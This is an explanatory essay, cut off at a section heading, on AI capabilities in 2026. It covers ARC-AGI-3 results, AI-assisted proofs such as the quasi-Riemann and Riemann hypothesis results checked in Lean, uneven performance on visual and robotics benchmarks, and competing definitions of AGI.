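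Outside developers have since reported nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) claimed in August to have won all 183 public levels with an agent running on GPT-5.6. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness in which the model writes a plan to a file, a program carries it out and records any bad moves, and the model plans again. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another such harness, explains that ARC Prize doesn't release its private games for general academic use, so outside teams normally work with the 25 public ones. Anyone has been able to study those games since March. Most scores on them are self-reported, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that the foundation can't confirm that they are authentic. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same systems would do in a game that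 neither the model nor its developer had seen.

Astra's 99.9% doesn't have this weakness, because ARC Prize ran the test itself on semi-private games. Retained reasoning and compaction also don't give a model any information about the games. They are general features that OpenAI's customers use for other work, and people playing the games didn't have to forget their thoughts after every move. The 99.9% is the better measure of whether an available AI system can learn these games. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same support in that setting. Chollet accepts the "potential parity issue" that different settings create, provided that the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

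With the Provider Adapter, Astra clearly exceeds the human baseline. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, presumably in these runs. That makes it better than a typical first-time player who finishes the level. The score doesn't show whether Astra beats the best player, because it stops rising soon after a model passes the baseline.

Counting actions may also favor a model. The testers earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had more reason to hurry than to save moves. A person can also learn a lot by pressing keys to see what happens. A model can think for a long time before each move without losing any points.

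EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the September scores at the end of October. A successor benchmark is likely, since a score of 99.9% leaves little room to improve. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation was planning annual releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with foundation co-founder Mike Knoop.

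### A test that does not use people as the standard

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to the whole approach of the ARC tests. He thinks puzzles that suit people only test whether a machine behaves like a person, and people are poor at logic and arithmetic. He and his colleagues published an alternative called SuperARC in *Nature Communications* in 2026, and he explained the reasoning behind it in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).

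SuperARC treats intelligence as two connected abilities, compression and prediction. A very short program can print a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Whoever finds the short program has understood the pattern and can predict the next digit. Zenil sees the history of science the same way, since astronomers replaced long tables of planetary positions with a few laws. He reserves "superintelligence" for a system that flawlessly finds such short descriptions and predicts everything that isn't random.

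The researchers gave leading models, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, increasingly complex problems of this kind. The models did poorly on all but the simplest problems, and some newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that developers have been optimising models for tests designed around people, and that the models combine pieces of their training data but can't go beyond it.

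That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. A newer model could also do worse because its developer had tuned it for other work, or because the wording of the questions suited it less. Zenil acknowledges that AI systems have recently solved old mathematical problems creatively, and he credits this to their connection with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. This explanation supports his long-held view that AI needs such systems. He also says that language models without them have gone further than he expected.

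SuperARC has a more basic limitation as a test of whether models are superhuman, because it measures them against flawless performance. No person meets that standard, as Zenil intends, and no machine can fully meet it either, because no program can find the shortest description of every sequence, as mathematicians have known since the 1960s. A model can therefore fall far short of superintelligence in Zenil's sense and still be better than everyone alive at finding patterns. Finding out whether a model is better would require people's scores on the same problems.

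### How much data, and what stays learned

Astra's result concerns how efficiently a model learns once a game has started. Chollet's formula also counts all the preparation before the game. Bowman estimates that a language model trains on more than 10,000 times as much text as a person has encountered by adolescence. If Astra and a teenager learn a new game in the same number of moves, the teenager may still be the more efficient learner because she needed far less preparation.

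The factor of 10,000 probably exaggerates the difference. It counts only words, and a teenager has also spent years seeing, touching and moving things. The model also learns more from its text, including dozens of languages and most of medicine and law, while the teenager learns one or two languages and a few school subjects. Nobody has a fair way to divide a model's data among all the things it can do. An employer may not care about the difference, since the developer pays for pretraining once and then sells the result to millions of users. The difference matters more for subjects with little data, such as a rare disease with forty recorded cases, where the developer can't make up for slow learning by adding text.

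Models are also worse than people at retaining what they learn. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so Astra could finish a game in the Provider Adapter harness and have no record of it the next day unless software had saved its notes. A person who has solved a puzzle usually remembers the method, and with practice it becomes automatic.

Developers can partly replace this kind of memory with text. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions while it works. With it, models got through the early and middle parts of two Pokémon games without any help designed for those games. Bedi had GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public ARC games and gave them to another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which then scored 96.42. Such notes have an advantage over human memory because a developer can copy them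 to any number of models at once. But the model has to reread them each time, and they take up part of the limited text it can handle. They also suit some kinds of learning better than others. A manual can state the rules of a game, but most people couldn't learn to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's handwriting from one.

The other possibility is to change the model's parameters. In the 2024 ARC Prize competition, the best entries on ARC-AGI-1 reached 53.5% using test-time training, which briefly trains the model on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. That helps with the puzzle at hand, but building up knowledge over months is harder because training a neural network on new material can damage what it learned earlier. A developer also has to test the changed model again before customers can rely on it.

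## Discovering what nobody knew

A discovery has to be new to everyone. An ARC-AGI-3 game is new to the model that plays it, but the game's designers already know how to win. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who works out a known proof of Pythagoras's theorem by herself is creative only in the psychological sense, however clever the proof.

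Even in mathematics, it can be hard to tell whether an idea is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions already in print. He had marked the problems as open because he didn't know about those papers. GPT-5's search was useful, but it produced no new solutions.

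### Three kinds of creativity

Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. People can combine familiar ideas that nobody has put together before. They can explore the possibilities that a set of rules allows, as a chess player does when looking for a new opening. Or they can change the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Hindustan Times gives the example of subtracting three from two, which a calculator could not do before mathematicians had the concept of negative numbers.

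These kinds can be hard to tell apart. Descartes combined geometry with algebra when he described curves by equations, but this also let mathematicians ask questions they could not have asked in either subject alone. Often people can tell whether an idea changed the rules only after others have used it for a while.

### Patel's puzzle

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models had not made a single discovery by connecting facts from the large part of human writing they had memorised. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice connections that specialists had missed, such as a known drug that ought to relieve the symptoms of another disease.

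In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, connected two groups of papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other reported that blood flows poorly in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a later trial gave some support to the idea. This is creativity by combination, and a language model trained on both groups of papers should be well placed for it.

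One answer to Patel was that the models of 2023 were not good enough at reasoning, and that discoveries would come as they improved. Another was that people don't make such discoveries either. Someone who knows *n* facts could compare *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of them. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and checking one pair per second would take almost 16,000 years. Swanson found one link that many well-read doctors had missed, so Patel may have overestimated how much a person with that much knowledge would discover.

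Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, offered a third answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People keep thinking about what they know while they walk or wash, and they occasionally connect two ideas. A model computes only when it receives a request, and its parameters don't change afterwards. Gwern proposed a program that would repeatedly pick two ideas at random, have a model look for a link between them and judge whether it was interesting, and store the good links for later use. Most pairs would produce nothing useful, so the program would be expensive to run.

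It's also possible that training discouraged discovery. Pretraining rewards the likeliest continuation of a text, and a new idea is usually an unlikely one.

The first answer has held up best, since the discoveries came as models got better at reasoning. People picked well-known problems and had models work on them for a long time, usually with software that could check the result. None of the discoveries came from anything like Gwern's program.

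### From set problems to open ones

The hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, called Tier 4, are research-level questions whose answers only their authors know. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By then models had also begun to solve problems whose answers nobody knew.

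On May 20th OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the Erdős unit distance problem, which Understanding AI calls the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one centimetre apart when *n* points are drawn on a sheet of paper. Points in a well-chosen square grid give slightly more than *n* such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Precisely, he thought that the largest number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*<sup>1+*c*</sup> for every *c* above zero. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit.

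At least one mathematician had come close to the idea behind them. A reader's comment on vzocca quotes Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample at the suggestion of Boris Alexeev. Tsimerman planned to use number systems of bounded degree, a measure of how complicated the system is. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. The commenter says that growing degree was the approach that worked. If so, the quotation suggests that the model succeeded by exploring a route that an expert had seen and judged unpromising. The commenter also concludes, because Alexeev works for OpenAI, that someone supervising the model already had the key insight. The quotation doesn't support that, because Alexeev had suggested bounded degree.

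In August an unreleased version of Claude improved what mathematicians knew about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic had asked it to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it found an argument that at least 67.25% of certain points lie where Riemann conjectured they all do. The previous record was about 42%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

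The Navier–Stokes problem came next, in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one. OpenAI announced that its agents had found a breakdown in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, a case that the Institute's statement of the problem allows.

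On the same day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published similar results for three related sets of equations. They had also used AI, but they credited the basic idea to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked on it for years. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, apparently without an outside force.

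### The October release

On October 6th, OpenAI published hundreds of new results at once from an unreleased model. The exact count depends on what is included. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives 377 results, and Understanding AI gives 706. Many came with formal proofs that software can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

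The most important result concerned the prime numbers, those divisible only by themselves and one. There are 78,498 primes below a million. A formula that goes back to Gauss estimates 78,627, so it is wrong by 129. How large can this error get? The answer depends on the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

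Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. If none of these zeros has a real part above some number θ, the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* is at most about *x*<sup>θ</sup>. Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is that they all have real part exactly ½, which would make the error about as small as it could be. For primes up to a million, the error would be below about 550.

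Before October, nobody had proved such a limit for any θ below 1. OpenAI's model then proved one, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had developed some of the techniques in the proof. The proof used no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that one would need them. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with many of these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

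This is close to what Patel had asked for. The pieces were already in print, and some of the people who had produced them were still working on the problem, but a model was the first to combine them.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20th Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website claiming to have proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He also claimed to have proved the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. The note came with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

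Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. A month earlier, Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The Metaculus forecast was 2035, down from the 2040s in July, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude also thought an early proof unlikely, and when asked, it put the chance of one within 40 days at 0.05%.

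Referees would normally take years to check an argument of this length. Lean made it possible to check the proof in a day because its kernel, a small program at its centre, tests whether every step follows from the axioms of logic and mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is old-fashioned, literal software that has nothing in common with a language model.

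A formal proof can still mislead if it proves a different statement from the famous one, relies on an extra assumption, or passes only because of a fault in the checking program. The two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, addressed all three possibilities in a joint statement on November 21st. Techno-Science (2026) reports that the reviewers compiled all 175,187 files and found no additional unproven assumptions. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately written checking programs accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

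The certificate therefore leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true, but it does not establish whether the ideas were original or who had them. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

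### Who did what

The starting point was a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov that settled a simpler version of the hypothesis, about systems built from polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov used the fact that a polynomial can equal zero several times over at the same point, which one can detect by differentiating it. Whole numbers cannot be differentiated, so the method did not seem to apply to them.

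In his note, Alpöge says that he had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he found the right place to try the combination on the real problem. The substitute for differentiation was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". His example is Claude's suggestion that the chain should have √*X* links for primes up to *X*, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that to astonish other mathematicians.

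A simplified inequality shows why the length matters. Let *R* be the error that the proof has to limit and *m* the number of links. Each link strengthens the limit on *R* by the same amount, but the cost of keeping the chain under control grows with *m*². Without constants and smaller terms, the inequality might look like

*mR* ≤ *X* + *m*², so *R* ≤ *X*/*m* + *m*.

With a short chain the first term is large, and with a long chain the second is. The sum is smallest when *m* = √*X*, where it is 2√*X*, roughly the error that the Riemann hypothesis allows. (The actual proof is vastly more complicated.)

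On this account, a person chose the problem and the approach, and the model supplied much of the proof, including steps the person could not have supplied. Alpöge adds, in a footnote quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, that he is not yet expert in Claude's parts and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

Anyone can run the checkers to verify the proof, but Alpöge's account is the only evidence for how credit should be divided between him and Claude. He works for the company that sells Claude, and he published the day after its shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive, and if he had wanted glory, he would have had reason to claim more of the credit. He won a national prize for young mathematicians and had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since his student days.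 Outsiders can't test whether Claude would have found the proof alone or with a less gifted partner, because Alpöge used an internal version of the model.

A human and an AI working together did what no mathematician had managed in 167 years. In chess, such pairs were stronger than programs alone for some years and then lost their advantage. If the same happens in mathematics, the human's contribution will shrink, and Alpöge's description of the last few weeks suggests that it is already shrinking.

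### A rival proof by hand

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public another attempt at the same theorem, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI, after more than a decade of work according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had shown his work to other mathematicians months before. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that Masullo released the manuscript early because of Alpöge's news and describes it as incomplete, with gaps in the logic. Mathematicians are still working through it.

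Long proofs of famous conjectures often turn out to have a gap that nobody can close, so Masullo's draft is not yet evidence that a person could have proved the hypothesis unaided. If the draft holds up, the Riemann proof will be an example of speed rather than of something beyond human reach. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6th, when OpenAI published a related argument, to November 16th, less than six weeks later.

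### Is any of it new?

Mathematicians have a proof that they trust but cannot explain. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check it, said, "We don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett 2026). Alpöge does not fully understand it either. He said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking. Landymore gives the true length as 60,000 pages.

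Much of that length turned out to be unnecessary. On November 25th other researchers at Anthropic used Claude to produce one version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be easier to follow, and another of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version proves the same results as the original in less than a two-hundredth of the length. A formal proof is also usually longer than the same proof written for people, by a ratio called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026), so 76,000 lines of Lean may correspond to a long but readable book. Rubinstein has begun writing an account of the ideas, with help from three companies' AI systems. By late November one draft had reached 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several steps.

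Until someone finishes that work, judgements about the proof's originality are first impressions, and they differ. Keating, who had found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, thinks this one uses "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician and a Fields medallist, says it is too early to tell how much is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique. He says it seems to use "an awful lot of mathematics". Tao's preliminary view was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in two large areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. That suggests the proof combines a very wide range of existing theories, though it doesn't rule out something new among them.

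Tao had said in a March interview with Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In Boden's terms, the first changes the rules and the second is a combination. If Claude only combined known ideas, then by Tao's account its Riemann proof would still be something mathematicians had hoped to get from the problem. It would also mean that existing theories reached further than anyone knew.

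In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the British mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof with Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The comparison suits Claude's √*X*, which also looked absurd at first and turned out to be right. But Move 37 was exploration, because it was a legal move that people had neglected and the rules of Go did not change.

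### Where the discoveries stop

Successes get more news coverage than failures, so a list of solved problems is weak evidence of how often models succeed. One AI system attempted 68 open Erdős problems on a fixed budget and solved two, about 3%. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and a stronger model or a larger budget would presumably solve more. Still, the same technology solves nearly every problem in FrontierMath's top tier but can fail on most of a list of open problems, because benchmark writers choose problems that they themselves could solve.

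Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for over twenty years, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the Riemann proof differs from earlier results. Those may have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. This is a good reply to the charge that the problem was chosen after the result was known. But it doesn't show how often the models succeed, because the companies have not published a list of the famous problems on which their models failed.

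All of these results also come from a subject in which software can check answers, so failed attempts do little harm. Understanding AI notes that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything with a definite test, which he thinks includes improving AI itself.

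In biology, it can be much harder to say what a model has discovered. Suppose researchers who have studied an enzyme for years put their unpublished findings in a prompt, and the model then explains how the enzyme works. The prompt may already have contained an essential part of the discovery. An experiment can show whether the explanation is right but not who first had the idea, and no equivalent of Lean exists for that question.

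Even within mathematics, a checker can only confirm that a proof is valid, not that a definition is fruitful or a problem worth solving. Tao argued in a lecture last summer, which McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should care less about being first to prove a result and more about giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Models have helped with this too, by shortening the Riemann proof, but it is harder to measure whether a proof is the right one than whether it is shorter.

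### Which doubts remain

A model can produce things that were not in its training data. No text contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis before OpenAI's, and the experts who have analysed that proof recognise its pieces but had never seen them combined. The claim that models cannot reason in new ways is therefore false if it means that a model can only repeat its training data.

Models may only rearrange known ideas, as a more careful sceptic could argue, but a rearrangement can still be important. The specialists judge the quasi-Riemann proof to be both a rearrangement of known ideas and a major result.

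Nobody has yet shown that a model can change the space in Boden's sense, by introducing a concept that other mathematicians then need. The Riemann proof may contain such a concept, but as of December 2026 no one understands it well enough to say. Changing the space is also a very high standard. Most professional mathematicians spend their careers combining and exploring, and prove good theorems without ever changing the rules of their subject, so a model that never changed them could still be better than nearly all mathematicians.

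Part of Patel's puzzle also remains unsolved. He had imagined someone who notices a connection without being told where to look, as Swanson did when he came across fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome while reading about each for other reasons. In August Claude found something nobody had asked for, but it was working on the Riemann hypothesis at the time because Anthropic's staff had told it to.

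## Uneven abilities and what it takes to be superhuman overall

In the same autumn that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why someone in a video had stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

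Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A model is jagged if it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder. People are uneven too. Most recognise a friend's face more easily than they multiply two six-digit numbers. But the order of difficulty is different for a model, so human experience is a poor guide to which tasks will be hard for it. Ethan Mollick and colleagues made the idea popular in 2023 with an experiment on management consultants. GPT-4 helped the consultants with most tasks, but on one that looked no harder, those who used it were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

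A high total score can hide this unevenness even within one exam. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) gave models the history paper of the Polish school-leaving exam. Every model placed at or above the 94th percentile of human candidates, but results varied considerably by task type, kind of source material and region. Models did worst on questions that required a sense of what life was like in communist Poland.

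### Questions that people find easy

Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure how reliably models answer elementary questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each containing slight variations on one task. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives the example of a picture of a neon sign, for which the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly at least once in every family, but it got all attempts right in only 92.4% of them, so it made at least one mistake in about ten families.

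That is a small failure rate, and people also misread signs and skip words. Google gave no human score in its announcement, so the 92.4% doesn't establish that Astra is less reliable than a person. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) notes that the evaluation is not independent, because Google sells models of its own. Future scores will be even harder to compare with people's, because Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* selected its questions in much the same way.

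*Humanity's Sixth Sense* has a human baseline. Its 522 questions are about things that a picture or video implies without showing. Twenty people answered them in their own words, as the models did, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every point on a marking list.

| Type of question | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What happened before, what caused it, what comes next | 97.0% | 58.2% |
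| Space, size and what will fit where | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Intentions, roles and social rules | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and unstated consequences | 89.2% | 55.6% |

The researchers' choice of questions raised the human scores. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers threw out 85% of them over three rounds, including any on which people disagreed about the answer. Disagreement among models did not disqualify a question. A model's score on social questions therefore partly measures its agreement with the annotators, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Still, this selection can't explain why the best model missed nearly half of a set of questions with clear answers. The pictures mattered, since Astra scored only 6.6% without them.

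### Seeing, inferring and slipping

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging a size or the direction someone faces, or mistaking one person for another. Another 41% were failures to infer something the picture didn't show, such as a motive or the number of objects behind a box. Only 5% came from poor reasoning about facts the model had right.

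The border between perception and inference errors is debatable. The researchers counted overlooking a decisive clue as a failure of inference, and this alone caused 21% of all the wrong answers. If it is counted as a failure of perception instead, perception accounts for about three quarters of the errors and inference for about a fifth. Reasoning failures account for 5% either way, which fits with what models can do in mathematics.

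It also explains why more reasoning helped so little. On questions about what had happened before a picture was taken, Astra's score fell from 64% to 50% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort by one step, although more effort helped on most other kinds of question. Tools for inspecting the images helped more. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7% with a harness that let it inspect the images more closely, and Astra reached 59.3% with another. Across all combinations of model and harness, overlooked clues fell from 154 to 110. Depth errors, in which a model assumes that things overlapping in a picture are lined up in space, only fell from 102 to 101, since enlarging a flat picture doesn't restore its depth.

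Inconsistency is a separate problem. Whenever GPT-6 Astra failed an attempt on the First Exam, it solved another attempt in the same family. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual tasks that people find easy, gives a model three tries at each question and counts the question as solved if any try succeeds. This removes most of the occasional slips, yet the best overall score was 65.6%. Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual differences but 31.7% of those on grounding, which means finding the thing in the picture that the words refer to. That was the best grounding score of any model.

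Different models also tend to fail for the same reasons. When at least five models missed a question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, typically 80% of them missed it for the same reason. Random slips would have had more varied causes. The best models therefore seem to have two weaknesses. They occasionally miss elementary questions that they can answer, and they lack some visual abilities that nearly all sighted people have. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can reduce the first weakness, but it does not reduce the second.

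### A robot, an office and a list of errands

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes the ten household and industrial tasks. The model sees through a camera in the robot's head and writes code to move the robot's 29 joints, while separate software keeps the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save notes before its scored attempts, which took place in rooms it hadn't seen.

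GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, a score that includes partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. But none of them put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. The main difficulty was grasping. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate experiment with a dish that the models knew to be fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

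A child can put clothes into a washing machine, but she uses her own hands. Someone who had to move a robot's fingers by writing code might also fail, and Laurente-Ticong reports no human score. She also describes an experiment with real robot arms that suggests the controls matter a great deal. Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with an improved version, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. So the laundry result is a fair measure of whether these systems can do housework today, but it probably understates what the models know about laundry.

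Models do better at office work than at physical work, but they are still unreliable. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a process with several steps. On a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), published in late November, still described many models as poor at basic office tasks. Without human scores on the same tasks, though, it is unclear whether an office worker would fail less often.

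Results were more favorable on everyday personal tasks. On November 2nd OpenAI published LifeVal, a test based on a survey of 3,995 people about where an assistant would save them time, according to Playtech's *ChatGPT vrea să îți facă viața mai ușoară* (2026). About 100 users then wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* gives Astra's overall score as 80%, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Astra scored 98% at organising volunteers before a flood and 90.4% at planning meals for a parent with diabetes. Since single tasks get partial scores like these, the 80% presumably measures the share of criteria Astra met, not the share of tasks that would have ended well. LifeVal is also OpenAI's test of its own model, and it has no published human score either.

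### Four ways to get one verdict

Whether a model counts as superhuman overall depends heavily on the method used to combine these results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of four abilities. A model scores 95 for knowledge, 90 for reasoning, 40 for judging images and 15 for remembering what happened in earlier weeks. The economy has only four occupations, and the model can do a job as well as a person if it scores at least 50 on every ability the job requires.

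| Occupation | Abilities required | Share of all wages | Can the model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Knowledge, reasoning | 35% | Yes |
| Programming | Reasoning | 20% | Yes |
| Building inspection | Knowledge, images | 15% | No |
| Project management | Reasoning, memory | 30% | No |

Four common rules then give these results:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all abilities | 60, against the person's 50 | Better than a person |
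| Weakest ability | 15, against 50 | Far worse than a person |
| Share of paid work | 55% of wages | Better than people at most work |
| Parity in every occupation | Two of four | Not yet at human level |

The average depends on how finely the test divides the abilities. If it has three scores for memory (say, for names, promises and past mistakes) and the model gets 15 on each, the model's average over six scores drops to 45, below a person's. With three scores for knowledge instead, its average would be about 72. Something like this happened on RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra briefly had the highest average because many tasks needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra struggled with precise movements, and a couple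 more tasks that required them might have put another model first.

An average also lets a great strength make up for a great weakness. Capping each ability at the person's score prevents this. The model's scores then become 50, 50, 40 and 15, which average 38.75, or 78% of the person's average. But a capped average can never exceed 100%, so it can show that a model has reached the human level but not that it has passed it.

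The weakest-ability rule has the opposite fault, because adding a single ability to the list can change the result. A model with no sense of smell fails if the list includes smell, whatever else it can do. Parity in every occupation is easier to meet in this respect, since hardly any office job requires a sense of smell.

The share of paid work a model does depends on the economy as well as the model. Suppose legal research becomes so cheap that it falls to 15% of wages, while project management rises to 50%. The model now does 35% of paid work instead of 55%, even though its abilities haven't changed. This could well happen, because people tend to spend less on work that a machine has made cheap, so the remaining jobs make up a larger share of spending. A model could therefore learn new tasks every year without ever doing most of the paid work.

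### Which rule the definitions use

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten parts, including knowledge, mathematics, vision, hearing and speed. Each part can add at most 10% to the total score. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

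OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its aims, defines AGI by the share of work at which systems outperform humans. Business Standard quotes the definition as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could fail at every task involving a picture and still qualify, since the definition requires only "most" work. The autonomy requirement is stricter, because a model doesn't meet it if an employee has to check each step.

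The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more demanding. It requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a standard that nine in ten professionals don't meet in their own job. The robot's trouble with laundry doesn't count under this definition because laundry is physical work, but it does count under OpenAI's because people are paid to do it.

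### Who says that it has happened

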